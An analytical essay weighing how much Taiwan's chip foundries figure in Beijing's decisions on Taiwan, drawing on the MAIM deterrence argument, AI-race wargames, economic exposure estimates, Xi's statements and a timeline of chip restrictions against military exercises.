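*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would sabotage a rival that was close to dominating them with AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could leave its rivals at its mercy. It could also lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore try to stop such a project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none should risk an open bid for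 dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues point to two precedents from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. The precedents show that people consider preventive war when a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, but they are at least as strong evidence that governments decide against it.

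MAIM also gives only limited support to the fear that China would strike TSMC. A foundry is a poor target for a state that thinks its rival is months away from superintelligence, because the rival can finish the project with chips it already has. In the example, one year after an attack began, the United States would still have 69 units, almost as many as on the first day. Sabotaging a training run or attacking the data centre would work much faster, and a cyberattack would carry less risk of a major war than a missile strike on Taiwan.

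Stopping the foundries would set a rival back far more if it still needed several years of growth in computing power. But a danger that is years away is easier to doubt, and it leaves time for other responses, such as negotiating, buying or smuggling chips, or building more fabs at home. An attack on TSMC to hold back American AI therefore makes most sense if Beijing is convinced that American AI will become dangerous in about two to four years. That belief is fairly specific but not absurd, since some people in the industry hold a similar one.

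### What role-playing games suggest

The tabletop game Intelligence Rising simulates such a race. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet or Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would radically transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024.

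In about a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan because of compute. When players used military force before the final stage of a game, it was mostly over Taiwan. Races often ended with the losing side using force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

Yet the facilitators concluded that Taiwan was "not determinative". Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made relations between the teams less stable. Similarly, in the worked example, American compute stagnates for two years after an attack and then starts to grow again.

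War in a third of the games does not imply a one in three chance of war in reality. The players knew they were in a game about an AI race, so AI probably weighed more in their decisions than it would in a real government's. They did not have to answer for casualties, a collapse in trade or a failed landing. The designers also had to decide in advance how much compute mattered and how an attack would affect it, and the players responded to what those rules rewarded.

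The findings come from a structured interview with the facilitators about what they remembered, which is less reliable than a systematic count of moves in every game. The facilitators say the games made them much more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI, but this concern comes from the same games and adds no independent evidence.

Role-play is better at revealing possible sequences of events. Thompson arrives at a Chinese attack on the foundries by reasoning from first principles. In the games, teams with no obligation to confirm his theory sometimes chose the same attack when compute became scarce. So the idea occurs readily to people under pressure in a race, and a planner would be unwise to assume that nobody in Beijing would think of it.

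### China's losses outside AI

AI computing power is one of the few things the United States would lose more of than China. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the American economy. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so it covers the effect on makers of phones, cars and machinery as well as on AI companies.

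This fits China's large chip imports. Its own foundries could replace some of the older chips, but a phone factory that lacks one advanced processor can't use the other parts. China's losses in a war could still be smaller than its estimated exposure, because it could ration chips, draw on stockpiles and order its foundries to serve the most important industries first.

The wider economic damage from a war would far exceed the damage to the chip trade. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled five paths for relations across the Taiwan Strait, from war to rapprochement. It estimated that a war between the United States and China would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of global output. That would be a worse shock than the Covid-19 pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

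China produces roughly a sixth of the world's output, so its proportional share of that loss would be about $1.8 trillion. Its actual loss would probably be larger, because the fighting would take place off its most industrialised coast and its opponents would try to cut off its trade. A limited strike that stopped the fabs without starting a war would cost less, but China could not count on keeping it limited.

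In the decision rule, these losses belong in L and C, and the American loss of compute belongs in D. Companies around the world are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, less than a tenth of what Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cost in its first year. Beijing would accept its share of that cost mainly to slow American AI only if it believed that AI was worth far more to the balance of power than companies now spend on it.

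## How much chips weigh in Beijing's decisions on Taiwan

Outsiders have to judge how much chips matter in Beijing's decisions on Taiwan from public statements, Chinese commentary and the government's behaviour. They have no records of Chinese leaders' discussions about Taiwan comparable to those historians have of Japanese and German leaders' discussions before they went to war in 1941.

### What Xi says about Taiwan and AI

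At a summit in Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi told President Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries. He warned that mishandling it would lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Neither chips nor AI appears in that account.

Xi and Trump did discuss AI at their next two meetings, but separately from Taiwan. In Washington on 24 September, Xi said that in AI the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He then asked the United States to oppose independence for Taiwan. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes this as the first time he had publicly asked Trump to change the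 American position. The United States usually says it does not support independence, which implies no effort to prevent it.

When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control and said Washington should "do the right thing" on Taiwan. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, so he apparently kept the old wording. AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) notes that the Chinese account left out American arms sales, which Beijing has repeatedly demanded Washington end. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Trump has been holding up a $14 billion arms package that Congress approved in January.

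Beijing's demands on Taiwan therefore concern the island's status and its weapons. That fits Sacks's view that China's leaders care most about keeping unification possible. But their silence about chips is weak evidence that chips don't matter to them. In Mayer and colleagues' bargaining model, each government has a reason to understate what it would lose in a war, and a leader who admitted needing Taiwan's chips would be telling Washington what to threaten. Beijing can also bargain over chips without mentioning Taiwan. Gan and Jiang write that China's control of rare earths has been key to limiting further American export controls, and using it that way harms China far less than a war would.

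Xi's stated remedy for dependence on foreign technology has been self-reliance. In 2016 he compared such dependence to building a house "on top of someone else's walls", as McKinney and Harris (2024) note in *Deterrence Gap*, their longer study of why China has not invaded. The Chinese government has also denied that chips are a reason for wanting Taiwan. After McKinney and Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to disable its fabs, Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, but it would have had good reason to publish a rebuttal even if the proposal had worried it.

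### Chinese writers on TSMC

The best-known Chinese call to take TSMC came from Chen Wenling, chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges. China's top economic planning agency oversees the centre, according to AJOT's *Top economist urges China to seize TSMC if US ramps up sanctions*. In a talk on 30 May 2022, Chen said that if the West imposed destructive sanctions on China, as it had on Russia, China must take back Taiwan and "get hold of TSMC", as Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar* translates it. She also said China could not let TSMC finish moving to the United States, where she thought it was building six plants.

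Chen spoke more than four months before the sweeping American chip controls of October 2022, so she was not reacting to them. Her condition was far broader than a ban on AI chips. It resembles McKinney's argument that controls imposed in peacetime cannot deter an attack, but it covers sanctions of every kind. In the earlier illustration, a China that depends on the foundries gains 75 points by attacking and loses 100. Suppose that 30 of the 100 come from the sanctions that would follow. If the West had already imposed those sanctions, China would lose only 70 more points by attacking, less than the 75 it would gain.

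Chen's job gives her some standing, but there is no sign that Xi or his generals took her advice. McKinney and Harris write that the government censored the remark. Officials may have disagreed with it or just found it embarrassing.

McKinney and Harris's other example is Chen Feng, a popular columnist. In December 2022 he called Taiwan's chip industry a springboard for China's economic transformation and wrote about its potential to shake American supremacy. They present this as an argument for seizing TSMC, but the column's title translates roughly as "The dawn of peaceful unification with Taiwan is quietly rising", so it is doubtful evidence that he wanted an invasion. In his later article, McKinney accepts that the two examples "may not in themselves be dispositive", but he thinks they show that influential people in China count TSMC among the costs and benefits of an invasion.

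Both writers treat TSMC as something China could gain, so their writing is evidence about S, the capture value in the decision rule. Neither shows that fear of losing Taiwan's chips holds Beijing back, which the silicon shield requires.

Other Chinese work on chips suggests a patient approach. A Fudan University report from October 2022, quoted by McKinney and Harris, predicted that American pressure would force China to build a more solid industry and become a stronger rival. According to the report, the United States would have an advantage only while China repaired the damage. A 2023 Chinese analysis, translated by CSIS, recommended concentrating resources on domestic chip production and using the size of China's market as leverage.

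Some strategists would rather attract Taiwan's chip companies than capture them. According to Townhall (2025), an American conservative website, they advised letting Taiwanese firms into China's market for domestically made substitutes, so that the two sides could "jointly build a complete industrial chain". This resembles an older strategy described by the Peking University professor Jiang Shigong, who wrote in 2022 that Beijing had relied mainly on economic means to bring about unification since the start of the century and had tried to avoid war where possible. Under this approach, China's trade with TSMC is useful because it draws Taiwan closer, and an invasion would end that benefit.

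### Does planning without Taiwan's chips show indifference to them?

In a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao infers Beijing's motives partly from the proposal to stop Chinese companies from using foreign foundries. If Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip production, she argues, separating China's AI industry from Taiwanese suppliers would work against that aim. She thinks the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing, whose interest in unification does not depend on any economic benefit.

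Her argument somewhat weakens the idea that China plans to capture the fabs for their output. A government that expected to own TSMC soon would have less reason to spend heavily on copying it. But it would still want fabs of its own, because the captured ones might stand idle for years.

One would also expect the same policy from a government preparing for war. If Beijing thought an attack would stop Taiwan's output, it would want Chinese companies to stop relying on that output beforehand. It would want the same if it hoped to destroy the fabs to hold back American AI. But a government with no plans for war would also want a domestic industry as protection against American export controls.

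China's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 chips may be more informative. A government that expected to fight soon would normally want to stockpile whatever the war would cut off, as Germany did before invading the Soviet Union. Beijing has instead let only limited numbers of H200s into the mainland.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far such evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that Beijing plans a war within a few years. If a government with such a plan would build its own chip industry with a probability of 0.9, and one without it would do so with the same probability, seeing the industry grow leaves the estimate at 25 percent. Now suppose a government planning war would turn away useful chips with a probability of only 0.2, against 0.5 for a government that was not. The observer's new estimate is

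**(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.12**

The refusal would then halve the estimated risk. But the chips Beijing has kept out of the mainland are reportedly in warehouses in Hong Kong, which it controls, and it could probably seize them within days in a war. If so, a government planning for war would have less reason to hurry them across the border, so the refusal is much weaker evidence of peaceful intentions.

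### Chip restrictions and military pressure

If losing access to chips makes Beijing more willing to use force, military pressure on Taiwan might rise after new restrictions and ease when sales resume. The table lists changes in China's access alongside Chinese exercises and deployments, and political events at the time.

| Date | Change in chip access | Military pressure | Political events |
|---|---|---|---|
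| September 2020 | Huawei loses TSMC | Nearly 40 aircraft approach Taiwan in two days | Senior American diplomat Keith Krach visits Taipei |
| August 2022 | American limits on Nvidia's best AI chips, late in the month | Large exercises with missile launches, before the limits | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taipei |
| October 2022 | Sweeping American controls | No large exercise | Communist Party congress |
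| April 2023 | None | Three-day exercise | President Tsai meets the new House speaker in California |
| August 2023 | None | One-day exercise | Vice-President Lai passes through the United States |
| October 2023 | American controls tighten | No large exercise | Beijing and Washington prepare for a summit |
| May 2024 | None | Two-day exercise | Lai becomes president |
| October 2024 | None | One-day exercise | Lai's National Day speech |
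| December 2024 | American limits on memory | Large naval deployment | Lai stops in Hawaii and Guam |
| April 2025 | H20 sales halted | Two-day exercise, before the halt | Lai had recently called China a "foreign hostile force" |
| December 2025 | Washington announces H200 sales | Two-day exercise | Washington approves about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan |

China held seven announced exercises in this period. Only two, in August 2022 and April 2025, fell in the same month as a new restriction, and each came before the restriction. The December 2025 exercise began three weeks after Trump said that China could buy a much better chip, so military pressure rose while China's access to chips was improving.

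The closest matches are September 2020 and December 2024, when unusual Chinese activity came within days of a loss of access. But an American official's visit in 2020 and Lai's stops on American soil in 2024 were more obvious provocations. Beijing has protested against such contacts for decades, and every row with a show of force also lists a political event of this kind.

Flights near Taiwan show a similar pattern. In 2020, Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence identification zone, the area beyond its airspace where it tracks approaching planes. The count was about 1,700 in both 2022 and 2023, so the sweeping controls of October 2022 brought no obvious increase. It rose above 3,000 in 2024, the year Lai took office.

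Public support in China for unifying with Taiwan by force also seems to have grown before the most important restriction, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. McKinney and Harris cite a 2013 survey in which 7 percent supported using force. Support was 53 percent in a 2019 phone survey of nine large cities and 55 percent in an online survey in late 2020 and early 2021, so nearly all of the increase came before the cutoff. The three surveys reached different groups of people, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, and people in China may not answer such questions freely.

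None of this rules out an effect of chips. China's armed forces grew throughout the period, so they could fly and sail more often each year regardless of trade. Elections and speeches in Taiwan may have caused exercises that would have happened under any chip policy. The quiet months are also hard to interpret, because Beijing had reasons to avoid a crisis during a party congress or before a summit. Causation could also run the other way, since Washington justified its controls partly by China's military growth.

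Exercises are a poor measure of willingness to invade. They train troops and express displeasure, and a government planning a surprise attack might hold fewer of them to avoid alarming its target. In November 2026, just after Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, Taiwan reported a single Chinese sortie on the day of the Xi-Trump meeting, according to ABC News. The low count probably had more to do with the summit, or even the weather, than with chips.

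A useful test would need many more changes in access, some of them unrelated to politics, and a measure of what Chinese leaders were considering. The dates do show that any effect of chip restrictions on military pressure has been too small to stand out from the effects of visits and speeches. The danger Thompson describes could still build slowly without appearing in the timing of exercises.

### What experts think restrains Beijing

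McKinney and Harris cite a 2022 survey of experts by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. All of the experts thought that if China invaded, it would already have taken the likely losses from a war with the United States into account. Their agreement suggests that Beijing takes American intervention very seriously. But they were considering a China that had decided to invade anyway, so their answer does not show whether chips or the American navy do more to deter Beijing.

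Evidence of specialists' views on chips is less systematic. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real*, based on interviews, reports that experts generally consider the claim that China's own need for Taiwan's chips deters an attack outdated and misguided. They disagree much more about whether chips would lead the United States to intervene. Because a journalist chose the interviewees, the interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, and calling the claim outdated leaves open whether it was once true.

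McKinney and Harris do think it was once true. They divide the factors that have discouraged an invasion into outside threats and China's domestic reasons for holding back, and argue that most of both have weakened.

| Deterrent | How it discouraged an invasion | What has changed, according to McKinney and Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's armed forces | Its air force could control the skies over the strait until the early 2000s | China now has the military advantage |
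| American intervention | China might lose, or win at too high a price | Washington's response is uncertain, and China has prepared for it for decades |
| The difficulty of governing Taiwan | Leaders doubted that they could absorb a hostile population | Beijing now worries about this much less |
| Hope of peaceful unification | A richer China might attract Taiwan | China's growth has slowed |
| The "One China" compromise | Vague wording let all sides put off the dispute | Closer American contact with Taiwan has eroded it |
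| Foreign trade and finance | War would endanger China's growth | China expects less from trade but still fears financial sanctions |
| Taiwan's chips | War would cut off supplies that China needs | Export controls have already cut off many of them |

McKinney and Harris do not rank these deterrents. They write that nobody can measure how much a single deterrent affects an adversary, so they look for evidence of each one, such as what leaders said at the time. By this standard, the evidence that chips deter Beijing is weaker than the evidence for several of the others. In 1975 Mao told Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Chinese fear of American intervention peaked in the late 1990s, after American carriers had sailed to Taiwan during a crisis and American bombs had hit the Chinese embassy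 in Belgrade. For chips, McKinney and Harris cite trade figures and the two Chinese writers who saw TSMC as a prize, but no Chinese leader who said that the risk of losing its chips was a reason to wait.

They also overstate how much the deterrent has weakened. They argue that the prospect of losing TSMC's products no longer gives Beijing a reason not to invade, and that soon there will be no supply left to cut off. But Chinese companies still have TSMC make advanced phone and computer chips, and China still buys more chips from Taiwan than from anywhere else.

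Their most useful point is that a deterrent's importance depends on how strong the other deterrents are. When China could not have crossed the strait, losing access to chips would not have affected its decision. In the earlier illustration, with the political gain from attacking at 60, dependence on the foundries determines whether China attacks only while all other costs of war are between 45 and 80. If those costs were 150 in the 1990s and have since fallen to 70, chips have gone from irrelevant to decisive without becoming more valuable. So decades of peace before Taiwan made advanced chips do not prove that chips are unimportant now.

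By the same reasoning, how much chips matter to Beijing depends on how far the other deterrents have weakened, and McKinney and Harris are unusually pessimistic about that. In January 2024 they put the chance of an invasion within ten years near the top of a range from 51 to 80 percent, with moderate confidence. They cite a survey in which 63 percent of experts thought an invasion in that time was possible but only 10 percent thought it was likely. If the majority is right, the other deterrents are probably still strong enough to restrain Beijing without chips.

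Even McKinney and Harris give chips a modest place in their advice. In *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), they still include the threat to disable the fabs among several deterrents that Taiwan and its friends could prepare quickly. But most of the measures they want this decade would make an invasion harder on China in other ways. They argue that Taiwan should buy mines, drones and missiles in large numbers, and that Japan and other neighbours should say in advance how they would punish an attack.
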